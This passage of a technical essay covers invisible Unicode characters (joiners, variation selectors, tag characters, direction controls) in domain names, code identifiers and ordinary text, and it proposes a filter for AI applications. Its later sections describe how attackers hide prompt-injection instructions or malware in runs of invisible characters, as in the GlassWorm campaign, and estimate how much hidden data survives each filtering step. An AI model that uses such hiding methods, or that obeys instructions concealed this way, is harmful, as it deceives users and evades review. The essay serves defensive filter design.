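| Persian "a letter" | heh, ZWNJ, alef | Accept | Accept (A1) |
| Malayalam "eyewitness" | ka, virama, ZWNJ, sa | Accept | Accept (A2) |
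| Sinhala "Sri Lanka" | sha, virama, ZWJ, ra | Accept | Accept (B) |
| Latin letters | a, ZWJ, b | Reject | Reject |
| "A letter", joiner doubled | heh, ZWNJ, ZWNJ, alef | Reject | Reject |
| "Eyewitness", joiner doubled | ka, virama, ZWNJ, ZWNJ, sa | Reject | Reject |
| Vowel mark after a ZWNJ | heh, ZWNJ, vowel mark, alef | Accept | Reject |
| ZWNJ at the end of a name | ka, virama, ZWNJ | Accept | Reject |
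| Vowel sign after a ZWJ | sha, virama, ZWJ, vowel sign | Accept | Reject |

In the Persian word, the character before the ZWNJ is heh (U+0647), which is not a virama, so the CONTEXTJ result depends on the joining types. Heh is dual-joining and the alef (U+0627) after the ZWNJ is right-joining. The two letters would connect without the ZWNJ, so both sets of rules allow it.

The Malayalam word contains ka, a virama, a ZWNJ and sa (U+0D15 U+0D4D U+200C U+0D38), and its spelling is incorrect without the ZWNJ. CONTEXTJ accepts the ZWNJ based only on the virama before it. A2 also checks that ka and sa are letters, which they are.

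"Sri Lanka" in Sinhala begins with sha, a virama, a ZWJ and ra (U+0DC1 U+0DCA U+200D U+0DBB). The ZWJ satisfies CONTEXTJ because it follows a virama, and B because the next character is a consonant and not a vowel sign. A domain label cannot contain the space between the two words, but the Consortium considers the name legible without it. Removing the ZWJ changes the first cluster so much that the Consortium calls the result unacceptable.

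The Latin letters fail every test because "a" is not a virama and does not join cursively to other letters. Replacing the ZWJ with a ZWNJ gives the same result.

Doubling the ZWNJ in the Persian word makes both copies fail, because each is next to another ZWNJ, which is a non-joining character. In the Malayalam word, CONTEXTJ accepts the first copy because it follows a virama and rejects the second because it follows a ZWNJ. Under the 2012 correction, one valid ZWNJ is not enough, so the label fails. Neither set of rules accepts two joiners in a row, so a long run of invisible characters cannot pass as part of a name.

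### Sequences that the rules misjudge

Both sets of rules use properties of characters to predict what a reader will see, and in some scripts the prediction is poor. Tamil is the clearest example. The Consortium says that Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that A1, A2 and B allow look the same without it. The word *akkā*, "older sister", shows how this happens:

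- Without a ZWNJ: U+0B85 U+0B95 U+0BCD U+0B95 U+0BBE, displayed as அக்கா.
- With a ZWNJ: U+0B85 U+0B95 U+0BCD U+200C U+0B95 U+0BBE, also displayed as அக்கா.

The second spelling has a letter, a virama, a ZWNJ and another letter, as A2 requires. But Tamil draws this virama as a dot above the first consonant and leaves the two consonants separate anyway, so the ZWNJ has no visible effect. Someone could register the second spelling to imitate the owner of the first. The Consortium suggests that software with script-specific rules allow joiners in Tamil only in the one exceptional sequence.

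The rules also reject some joiners that do affect the display. In Bengali, the English loanword "rally" begins with ra, a ZWJ, a virama and ya (U+09B0 U+200D U+09CD U+09AF). The ZWJ keeps ra in its full shape, with ya attached to it. Without the ZWJ, ra becomes a small stroke above ya, which gives a different spelling. CONTEXTJ and B both require a virama before the ZWJ, but here ra comes before it, so they reject the correct word.

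The Consortium gives two patterns for this order, `$L ZWNJ $V $L` and `$L ZWJ $V $L`, which usually produce a visible difference. More advanced software may accept them. The basic rules leave them out, and the Consortium considers it unclear whether the distinction is important enough in identifiers. Leaving them out may be reasonable for user names, but a filter for ordinary Bengali text would have to keep this ZWJ.

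The Persian abbreviation for the Hijri calendar, heh followed by a ZWJ, fails for a similar reason. Whistler could think of no Arabic-script domain name that would need a ZWJ, and he was probably right, since few people would want this abbreviation in a domain name. The Consortium intends its rules to cover the language of newspapers, street signs and company names. It deliberately leaves out prayers and teaching materials, including examples that show one form of a letter on its own, though a document may contain all of these.

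Even a rule for each script would not solve Saleh's problem with tah and zah, because the same joiner can be visible in one font and invisible in another. A registry can only judge by the fonts most people use.

### How registries tighten the rules

The purpose of CONTEXTJ was to confine joiners to scripts whose registries would know how to use them. Klensin never expected it to prevent every confusing name. A registry for an Indic script should know where a joiner has an effect and write its own restrictions. A registry that mainly handles Latin or Cyrillic names may not know that joiners exist, and should not accept them in those scripts. Klensin and Freytag (2024) return to this division of responsibility between the standard and the registries in their October draft, *Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)*.

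Registries can write their restrictions as "label generation rules", a format for computers defined in RFC 7940. The text of RFC 7940 by Davies includes a context rule taken from the IDNA standard as an example. The Unicode Consortium describes five things a registry can do with the format:

- List the characters or sequences that it permits.
- Restrict a character to certain sequences. For Tamil, this could be the one sequence that needs a joiner.
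- Require or prohibit particular surroundings, which is enough to express A1, A2 and B.
- Declare two spellings to be "blocked" variants, so that registering one prevents anyone from registering the other.
- Test the label as a whole, for example to prevent a mixture of digits from different sets.

Blocked variants are particularly useful for joiners, because the registry does not have to predict how each font will display them. It could treat every Persian label as equivalent to the same label without its ZWNJs. The first customer could register the correct spelling, and nobody could then register the lookalike. But the registry could not register both the Persian for "a letter" and the Persian for "names of", which look different to any Persian reader.

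ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, requires registries to publish their rules. Under its 2018 guidelines, a registry must list every character it permits and reject names that contain any other. The list must also include any context rules, and new lists must use the RFC 7940 format (ICANN, 2018).

ICANN takes the simplest approach for the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .ir: its *Maximal Starting Repertoire* (2019) excludes both joiners from the characters that experts may consider. The current rules, version 6, cover 27 scripts, including Arabic, Malayalam and Sinhala, according to ICANN's *Root Zone Label Generation Rules* (2015, since updated). They were released on 25 September 2025 (NicNames, *ICANN Releases Version 6 of Root Zone Label Generation Rules*, 2025).

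ICANN's *Root Zone Label Generation Rules (RZ LGR-6) Overview and Summary* (2025), a draft from that May, explains the principles behind this caution. Experts should exclude a character if they have any doubt about it, and rules for the root should not require deep knowledge of a script. ICANN can hardly withdraw a character once a registered name contains it. The starting list includes only characters that IDNA permits without a context rule, so the joiners are excluded even if a context rule for them works well.

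Excluding joiners does little harm in the root zone, because it contains few names and an applicant can choose one that needs no joiner. It does more harm in the names below the root, where Persian businesses and newspapers register. Iran's registry argued for admitting the ZWNJ in messages from 2008 and 2009, but these are too old to establish what .ir accepts today. A national registry's current published table is the best starting point for anyone who wants to copy its approach.

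### Joiners in programming languages

A compiler normally treats two names in a program, such as those of variables or functions, as different if any character differs, even an invisible one. An attacker could therefore add a function whose name differs from that of an existing function only by a hidden ZWJ. A reviewer would see what looks like a call to the existing function, but the program would run the attacker's.

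Unicode's General Security Profile, a recommended set of characters for identifiers where security matters, included both joiners as exceptions until version 15.0. That version reclassified them as restricted because allowing them in programming languages affects security and usability. If a language follows the profile but still allows joiners, its designers should declare the change and apply A1, A2 and B. The Consortium still warns that a complete ban on joiners makes it impossible to write some common words correctly.

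JavaScript is more permissive. Ecma International's *ECMAScript® 2024 Language Specification* (2024), which defines the language, describes the joiners as characters that make necessary distinctions and allows them in names after the first character, without a context rule. A JavaScript program may therefore contain two different variables that both look like "total", one of them with a ZWJ between the t and the o. Rules A1, A2 and B would reject the one with the ZWJ.

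The disagreement came up again in January 2024 on a C++ mailing list. Unicode's basic rules for identifiers, which are separate from the security profile, allowed joiners unless a language opted out. Corentin Jabot found this surprising and thought languages should have to opt in, because of the security risk and because a language that accepts joiners also has to implement the context rules.

Leroy (2024) answered that modern languages, including Persian, need the joiners for correct spelling. He added that excluding them would not make names much safer, since the basic rules had always allowed 260 variation selectors (including the four Mongolian ones) and would always have to. Selectors have a visible effect even less often than joiners do.

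Unicode's experts have also argued that the context rules backfired. The rules were meant to make Persian names possible, but they were so complicated that implementers tended to exclude joiners altogether. Jabot's objection fits this account, since he treated the work of implementing the rules as a reason to leave joiners out by default. The check is harder to write and maintain than to run. The Consortium expects almost no loss of speed, because joiners are so rare in names that software would seldom have to test one.

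Leroy is right about variation selectors, but joiners can still cause harm. The point about selectors shows that a programming language needs protection against all invisible differences, which a rule for joiners alone cannot provide. A strict language could exclude the selectors as well, though this would somewhat inconvenience people who write Mongolian.

The Consortium's method for finding lookalike names offers another protection. Software makes a temporary copy of each name, deletes every default-ignorable character from the copy, and replaces characters that look alike with a common representative, such as a Latin a for a Cyrillic one. If a name has right-to-left letters, the software first puts its characters in display order. If the copies of two names match, a code editor or compiler can warn the programmer.

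This method would catch the two variables called "total", whether the hidden character was a joiner or a variation selector, and the Tamil spellings that pass A2. It would give a false alarm for a program that used both "a letter" and "names of" as variable names, because their copies are also identical. That should happen very rarely, and the programmer could ignore the warning. The program would keep its correct Persian spelling, since the software deletes characters only from the copy.

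## Checking invisible characters by context in ordinary text

The joiner rules for domain names and identifiers don't work well for emails and documents, because they reject joiners that ordinary text needs and don't test variation selectors, tag characters or direction controls. In March 2026 a group of Unicode experts proposed broader criteria for recognising invisible characters that have no function in their context. The Unicode Consortium adopted only part of the proposal, but a developer can combine its criteria with Unicode's published lists and separate joiner tests for each script. The resulting filter damages much less text than blanket stripping and gives an attacker far less opportunity to misuse invisible characters than having no filter.

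### Legitimate text that the identifier rules reject

Four ordinary uses of joiners fail both CONTEXTJ, the test for domain names, and Unicode's stricter rules A1, A2 and B.

| Text | Characters around the joiner | Why it fails | What deletion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman astronaut emoji | Woman, ZWJ, rocket | A ZWJ needs a virama before it | One picture becomes two |
| Persian abbreviation for "Hijri" | Heh, ZWJ | A ZWJ needs a virama before it | Heh looks like the digit five |
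| Bengali "rally" | Ra, ZWJ, virama, ya | The virama comes after the ZWJ | The word has a different spelling |
| Persian *kār-hā*, "jobs" | Reh, ZWNJ, heh | Reh never connects to the next letter | Nothing on the screen |

The Persian plural is the hardest of these to judge. *Kār-hā* (U+06A9 U+0627 U+0631 U+200C U+0647 U+0627) looks the same with or without the ZWNJ, because reh does not connect to the heh after it. Writers still type the ZWNJ because *-hā* takes one after many other nouns and few people think about which letters connect. They also use it to attach the ending to a Latin abbreviation such as PDF. No reader would notice if a filter deleted these ZWNJs, but a program that compares the text with the original would report a change in every such word.

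A registry can refuse a domain name that fails the test, but an assistant can't refuse a ten-page report over one stray joiner. It has to repair the text, and a careless repair can damage it. If someone types the ZWNJ in "a letter" twice, both copies fail the test, and a filter that deletes both turns the word into "names of". Deleting one copy and then testing the other again preserves the word.

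### The dispute about metadata

The March proposal grew out of a plan to use variation selectors for something other than choosing a character's shape. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a specification for attaching records of origin to media, including text written by AI. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain how it handles plain text, which has no separate place for such a record. The scheme encodes each byte of the record as one of the 256 variation selectors and adds these selectors to the text, where they remain when the text is copied and pasted. C2PA chose selectors because they are valid Unicode characters that software does not display.

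Constable and Hadley consider this a non-conformant use of valid characters, because Unicode defines selectors only for choosing a character's shape. They suspect that the EU's AI Act made the matter urgent. Its Article 50 requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable format, and regulators may expect such marking even in a plain .txt file.

Unicode's technical committee had already reviewed a proposal for two new control characters to declare AI involvement in a text. It generally agreed with its script experts that such information belongs in markup and that invisible controls may break searching and the shaping of letters. Constable and Hadley admit that this argument would probably not have persuaded C2PA, which recommends in its specification that the record be placed where it is unlikely to break searching or shaping.

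The standard left some room for the scheme. In version 17.0, the Unicode Consortium said that software that did not support a sequence should ignore the selector and leave it invisible. The text did not cover several selectors in a row, or a selector with no character before it.

### The March 2026 proposal

Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, set out to close this gap. They define a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a "variation base" followed by one variation selector. The base can be a letter, combining mark, number, punctuation mark, symbol or space, and must meet four conditions:

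- It is not a variation selector itself.
- It has combining class zero, so normalization never changes its order relative to other marks.
- It does not decompose into other characters.
- It does not merge with another character when normalization composes the text.

These conditions tie each selector to one character. The letter e can be a base, but the single code point for é cannot, because normalization can split it into an e and an accent. A selector after a line break or at the start of a text has no base. If two selectors follow the letter A, only the first belongs to a variation sequence.

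If a sequence has the right form but isn't on Unicode's lists, software should draw the base character and ignore the selector, because a later version of Unicode may assign that sequence a shape. Software should display a selector outside any sequence as a missing glyph, typically a box.

Freytag and colleagues also proposed defining any default-ignorable character as misplaced if software cannot reasonably interpret it in its context. They test this with eight criteria.

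| Character | Misplaced if |
|---|---|
| Variation selector | It is outside a variation sequence |
| Tag character | It is not part of a valid emoji tag sequence |
| Any default-ignorable character except a tag character | It repeats the character before it (almost always misplaced) |
| Hangul filler, which holds an empty place in a Korean syllable | No other Hangul character is next to it |
| Musical begin or end control | No visible musical symbol is next to it |
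| Shorthand control | No character of the Duployan shorthand script is next to it |
| Combining grapheme joiner, which affects sorting and the order of marks | It is not between letters or combining marks |
| Unassigned or deprecated character | Always |

They recommend displaying a missing-glyph box for all of these, citing spoofing and "cross-prompt injection attacks". The box would alert someone who looks at an email before passing it to an assistant. It doesn't help when an assistant opens the email by itself, so a filter for AI applications also has to change or flag the text.

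The criteria also leave large gaps for a filter to close. An attacker can put a selector after every letter of an ordinary paragraph, and each pair counts as a variation sequence, though an unlisted one. Software draws the letters and ignores the selectors. A paragraph of 500 unaccented letters could carry 500 hidden bytes with no misplaced characters.

Joiners face almost no restriction. A ZWNJ between two Latin letters passes, and only an immediate repeat fails. If an attacker has *k* invisible characters and can't use the same one twice in a row, each character after the first is chosen from *k* − 1 options and carries log₂(*k* − 1) bits. With just ZWJ and ZWNJ, that is zero bits, because the two can only alternate. Adding the word joiner gives one bit per character, and the run can be as long as the attacker likes.

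The ban on repeats would also catch some correct text. When two nested direction isolates end at the same point, their closing characters (U+2069) are adjacent. This can easily happen when software isolates a name at the end of a quotation that is itself isolated. Deleting the second closing character would leave the outer isolate open until the end of the paragraph. The proposal's "almost always" allows for such exceptions, but a program needs them to be specified exactly.

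### What Unicode 18.0 adopted

The Unicode Consortium's technical committee considered a revised version of the proposal in April 2026. According to the Consortium's minutes, the committee adopted the formal definitions of variation selector, variation base, variation sequence and the different types of sequence. It also agreed to update the guidance on the abuse of default-ignorable characters, particularly variation selectors.

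The decision leaves out the general definition of a misplaced default-ignorable character, which Freytag and colleagues had specifically requested in March. The editors' follow-up task mentions new behaviour only for misplaced variation selectors.

Mark Davis wanted stronger wording about making misplaced selectors visible, and further recommendations on tag characters. Markus Scherer answered that the working group had not reached consensus on earlier drafts with stronger wording and a broader scope, because many problematic edge cases came up. Peter Constable considered misplaced invisible characters in general a separate issue from C2PA's use of selectors. He agreed with Davis that the general issue was important but thought it was more complicated.

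The Unicode Consortium published the core text of version 18.0, *The Unicode Standard* (2026), on 16 September 2026. Its release notes, *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), list new definitions and requirements for variation selectors and sequences as the version's conformance changes. They mention no comparable requirement for joiners, tag characters or direction controls. Developers can therefore rely on the standard when they treat a run of selectors as improper, but they should treat the other seven criteria as expert suggestions.

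C2PA has kept its method of embedding a record as a run of selectors. *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a programming library, describes how to do this under version 2.4 of the specification and says that C2PA reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible. For source code and web pages, C2PA has alternatives that use visible comments or HTML elements.

### A combined filter

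The filter below combines Unicode's lists, the joiner rules, the Bidirectional Algorithm and the March criteria. No standard prescribes it in this form. The filter works on a copy of the text, and the application keeps the original.

1. **Prepare the text.** Assemble the complete input and convert codes such as HTML's `&zwnj;` into the characters they represent. Reduce immediate repeats of a joiner or direction mark to one.
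2. **Find emoji.** At each position, look for the longest emoji sequence on Unicode's lists, including spellings that lack an optional selector. Keep every invisible character inside it. Accept tag characters only in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.
3. **Look up variation selectors.** Check each remaining selector, together with the character directly before it, against Unicode's standardized, emoji and ideographic lists. Keep it if the pair is there. Mark all others, including any selector that follows another selector.
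4. **Test joiners by script.**
   - In Arabic-script text, keep a ZWNJ between two letters if at least one is Arabic. Keep a ZWJ if it gives a neighbouring letter a connected shape that the letter would not otherwise have.
   - In Indic scripts, keep a joiner after a letter with a virama, or between a letter and a virama. In Tamil, keep it only in the one sequence that needs it.
   - Mark joiners everywhere else.
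5. **Check direction controls.** Match opening and closing controls within each paragraph. If a closing control is missing, add it at the end of the paragraph, so that the opening one cannot affect text that the application adds later. Mark unmatched closing controls and all overrides. Then remove each remaining direction mark, or pair of controls, in turn and recalculate the display for both paragraph directions. If nothing changes, leave it out before testing the next one.
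6. **Check the rest.** Apply the March criteria to Hangul fillers, musical controls and similar characters. Keep a zero-width space in scripts such as Thai and Khmer. Delete soft hyphens and word joiners unless the application has to preserve layout.
7. **Act on the marked characters.** Choose one of the actions in the next table.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The character has a known function | Keep it |
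| One marked character by itself | Delete it and record the change |
| A direction override, or many marked characters scattered through the text | Delete them and flag the input |
| A run of marked characters | Replace the run with one visible symbol and flag the input |

Flagging can mean that the application warns the user or prevents the model from sending messages and running code until someone reviews the input. The application must decide how many marked characters make a run. This number affects only flagging, because the filter removes marked characters anyway. Eight might be a sensible start, because eight selectors hold eight bytes, too few for most instructions, but no experiment supports a particular number.

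Testing direction marks one at a time, and deleting each unnecessary mark before testing the next, prevents an error similar to the one with the doubled ZWNJ. If an RLM and an ALM both follow the exclamation mark after *shalom*, either one is enough to keep the exclamation mark on the correct side. A filter that tested each against the full text would find both unnecessary, and deleting both would move the exclamation mark.

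### The filter on real text and on hidden code

The next table applies the steps to examples of legitimate text and attacks.

| Text | Invisible characters | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian "a letter" | ZWNJ between heh and alef | 4 | Keep |
| Persian *kār-hā* | ZWNJ between reh and heh | 4 | Keep |
| "Hijri" abbreviation | ZWJ after heh | 4 | Keep |
| Bengali "rally" | ZWJ between ra and virama | 4 | Keep |
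| Woman astronaut | ZWJ between woman and rocket | 2 | Keep |
| Flag of Scotland | Six tag characters | 2 | Keep |
| Ms Watanabe's name | U+E0110 after 邉 | 3 | Keep |
| 555-1234 in Arabic text | LRM before the first digit | 5 | Keep |
| Tamil *akkā* | ZWNJ after the virama | 4 | Delete |
| Two Latin x's | ZWJ between them | 4 | Delete |
| Smiling face with a hidden sentence | Dozens of tag characters | 2 | Replace and flag |
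| Quoted string in program code | Thousands of variation selectors | 3 | Replace and flag |

The last example follows the pattern of GlassWorm, a criminal campaign that hid malware in open-source software and code editor extensions. In March 2026 Nitai Sasson described a sample of its code on Unicode's mailing list. One line passed a very long invisible string to a function called "decode". The hidden characters could not run on their own, so the attackers needed a little visible code to turn them into a program. Sasson thought this line looked suspicious enough for an ordinary code review to catch. Another participant, Peter, replied that Unicode's guidance on source code had not specifically covered runs of variation selectors.

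Suppose the string is an apostrophe, several thousand selectors and another apostrophe. An apostrophe can be a variation base, so under the March definitions it forms an unlisted sequence with the first selector. Software ignores that selector and shows every later one as a box. The combined filter rejects the first selector as well as the later ones, because Unicode does not list that sequence, and replaces the whole run with one visible symbol.

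Deleting the run would disable the malware in the filtered copy, but it would also remove the evidence. An assistant reviewing the code would see a function that decodes an empty string, which is odd but harmless. With the visible symbol and the warning, the assistant can tell that the string contained hidden characters. The application should also stop the original file from running, since the filter has changed only the copy sent to the model.

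A C2PA record looks much the same in step 3, so the filter will flag it. If an application makes an exception for text in C2PA's format, an attacker can use that format to get past the filter. The library's example adds the arbitrary words "manifest-bytes" to the sentence "Hello world.", and the library does not check signatures. It is safer to read the record from the original text, verify its signature with separate software, and send the model only the visible text.

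The order of these operations matters because a C2PA record can include a hash, a short value calculated from the text. The verifier removes the run of selectors, normalizes the remaining text and recalculates the hash. If the filter has already deleted a stray joiner elsewhere, the hashes will not match, and a legitimate document will appear to have been tampered with.

### How much an attacker can still hide

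Someone who can insert any of the 256 variation selectors can encode one byte in each (log₂ 256 = 8 bits), and nothing limits the length of the run. An instruction of 500 English characters needs 500 selectors placed after a single visible character.

The filter limits an attacker to sequences that Unicode lists. An ideograph with three registered sequences can appear with any of the three selectors or with none, which makes four choices and encodes at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The filter blocks a second selector after the same ideograph, so the attacker needs another visible ideograph for the next two bits. Hiding the 500-character instruction, which has 4,000 bits, would require 2,000 such ideographs.

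| What the attacker varies | Choices | Bits each | Visible characters or places needed for 500 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectors in a run, no filter | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| One selector or none after each letter, March criteria only | 257 | About 8 | About 500 |
| 邉 with the 16 sequences of the government's collection | 17 | 4.1 | About 980 |
| Ideograph with three registered sequences | 4 | 2 | 2,000 |
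| Heart in emoji style, text style or neither | 3 | 1.6 | About 2,520 |
| Optional ZWNJ after a letter such as reh | 2 | 1 | 4,000 |

These are upper limits for each method. An attacker can choose text with many suitable characters, and other collections register more sequences for 邉. Even so, an attacker using the sixteen sequences in the table could hide only about 51 bytes in a list of 100 customers named Watanabe. A document that contains one ideograph in a dozen forms is also unusual enough to justify a warning, unless it is a register or a study of characters.

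The attacker can hide less data in joiners that affect how a word looks than in joiners that don't. Removing the ZWNJ from *mi-ravam* leaves a visible misspelling, so hiding a long message this way would fill the text with strange spellings, except in words where Persian writers accept both forms. After the letter reh, the attacker can add or leave out a ZWNJ without changing how the text looks. Many Persian words contain reh or a letter that behaves the same way. If each word has one such place, which can hold one bit, the 500-byte instruction fits into 4,000 words, the length of a long article.

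The lenient rule in step 4 leaves this risk in place to preserve spellings like *kār-hā*. A stricter filter could keep the ZWNJ after a non-connecting letter only before common endings such as *-hā*, which would remove most of the hiding places. But it would need a list of endings for each language that uses the script, and Southern Uzbek has different endings from Persian.

Direction marks can carry little hidden data because step 5 keeps only those that affect the display. Where an RLM and an ALM have the same effect, the choice between them can still carry one bit. An attacker could hide more in tag characters if the filter accepted every valid flag, as the March criteria do. There are several thousand region codes, so each black flag could carry roughly 12 bits. Accepting only the three recommended flags reduces this to at most two bits, and readers would see the flags change.

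A filter for default-ignorable characters also misses some characters that appear blank. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which catalogues attack techniques, warns that private-use characters usually show nothing if the font does not define them. Deleting all private-use characters would damage Japanese administrative names that depend on the government's font. An application that never handles such names could reasonably flag long runs of private-use characters.

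Text can still carry some hidden data after filtering, but that data is more useful for marking a document or leaking a password than for giving instructions to a model. The models that Graves tested followed hidden instructions most often when the prompt explained how to decode them. For a message spread over the shapes of 2,000 ideographs, that explanation would be complicated and visible, so it would probably attract attention. An attacker who can also supply a decoding program, as in the GlassWorm attack, would have less difficulty.

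### Costs and likely errors

Blanket stripping needs only a short list that rarely changes, whereas the combined filter depends on data that Unicode updates regularly. Unicode 18.0 added 13,047 characters, four scripts and 27 standardized variation sequences, and the database of ideographic sequences has its own release dates. A filter with old data will delete the selector from a new sequence, so the reader sees only the base character. This is usually a small loss, and an isolated selector that isn't on the list should therefore not trigger an alarm.

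Errors are more likely in scripts that the filter's developers don't know. One public comment objected that the March proposal restricted shorthand controls too much. At the April meeting, experts could not immediately settle how the new definitions should apply to Mongolian. Roozbeh Pournader asked whether Mongolian sequences counted as standardized. Ken Whistler said they did, but that the committee might revise the definitions to match what software does in practice. Application developers usually know less about these scripts than the experts do, so they are likely to misjudge some cases.

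For a script without a tested rule, the filter can keep one joiner between two letters of that script and delete any others next to it. This preserves most correct spellings but still allows up to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) hidden bits between each pair of letters. A translation service for minority languages should probably accept that risk, but an assistant used only in Persian and English does not need to.

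Software often processes text in pieces, and a context test fails if a split separates a character from the context it needs. If one piece ends with the woman emoji and the next begins with the ZWJ and the rocket, the filter finds nothing before the joiner. A program that filters text as it arrives has to hold back the last complete emoji or word, and keep track of any open direction controls until the paragraph ends. An application that cuts documents into passages for a search index has the same problem, so it should filter the whole document before cutting it.

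Pieces of text that are safe separately can also become unsafe when the application combines them. A form might accept a name that ends with an opening isolate and then insert it before other text in the same paragraph. Step 5 prevents this problem by closing the isolate, but a final check of the assembled prompt is safer than relying on the checks in every form field.

The biggest practical problem may be that a developer has to combine an emoji parser, several data files, script properties and the Bidirectional Algorithm, each of which can contain bugs. An attacker could also submit a paragraph with 100,000 alternating direction marks and make step 5 calculate the display 100,000 times. The filter therefore needs a limit, after which it stops testing and flags the input.

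A simpler version gives most of the protection and seems a good trade-off for most applications. It deletes tag characters outside the three flags, removes selectors that aren't on Unicode's lists, and keeps at most one joiner or direction mark in any one place. It allows joiners next to a letter from a script that uses them, or where they join emoji, and it keeps properly paired isolates and embeddings that contain text. These rules remove long hidden runs while preserving nearly all the words and names in the examples above. They keep the invisible joiner in Tamil *akkā* and make it easier to hide a message spread thinly through a long text.

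Nobody has measured how well the combined filter works, and Freytag and colleagues give no false-positive or detection rates for their criteria. A useful test would run the filter on ordinary text in Persian, Bengali, Sinhala, Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese and Mongolian, and count how many legitimate invisible characters it removes. It would also run the filter on hidden messages in several encodings, including some that use one selector per letter, and measure how many bits survive.

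The results should report damaged documents as well as damaged characters, because a low error rate per character can still affect many users. If a filter wrongly deleted one ZWNJ in a thousand, a Persian document with 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).
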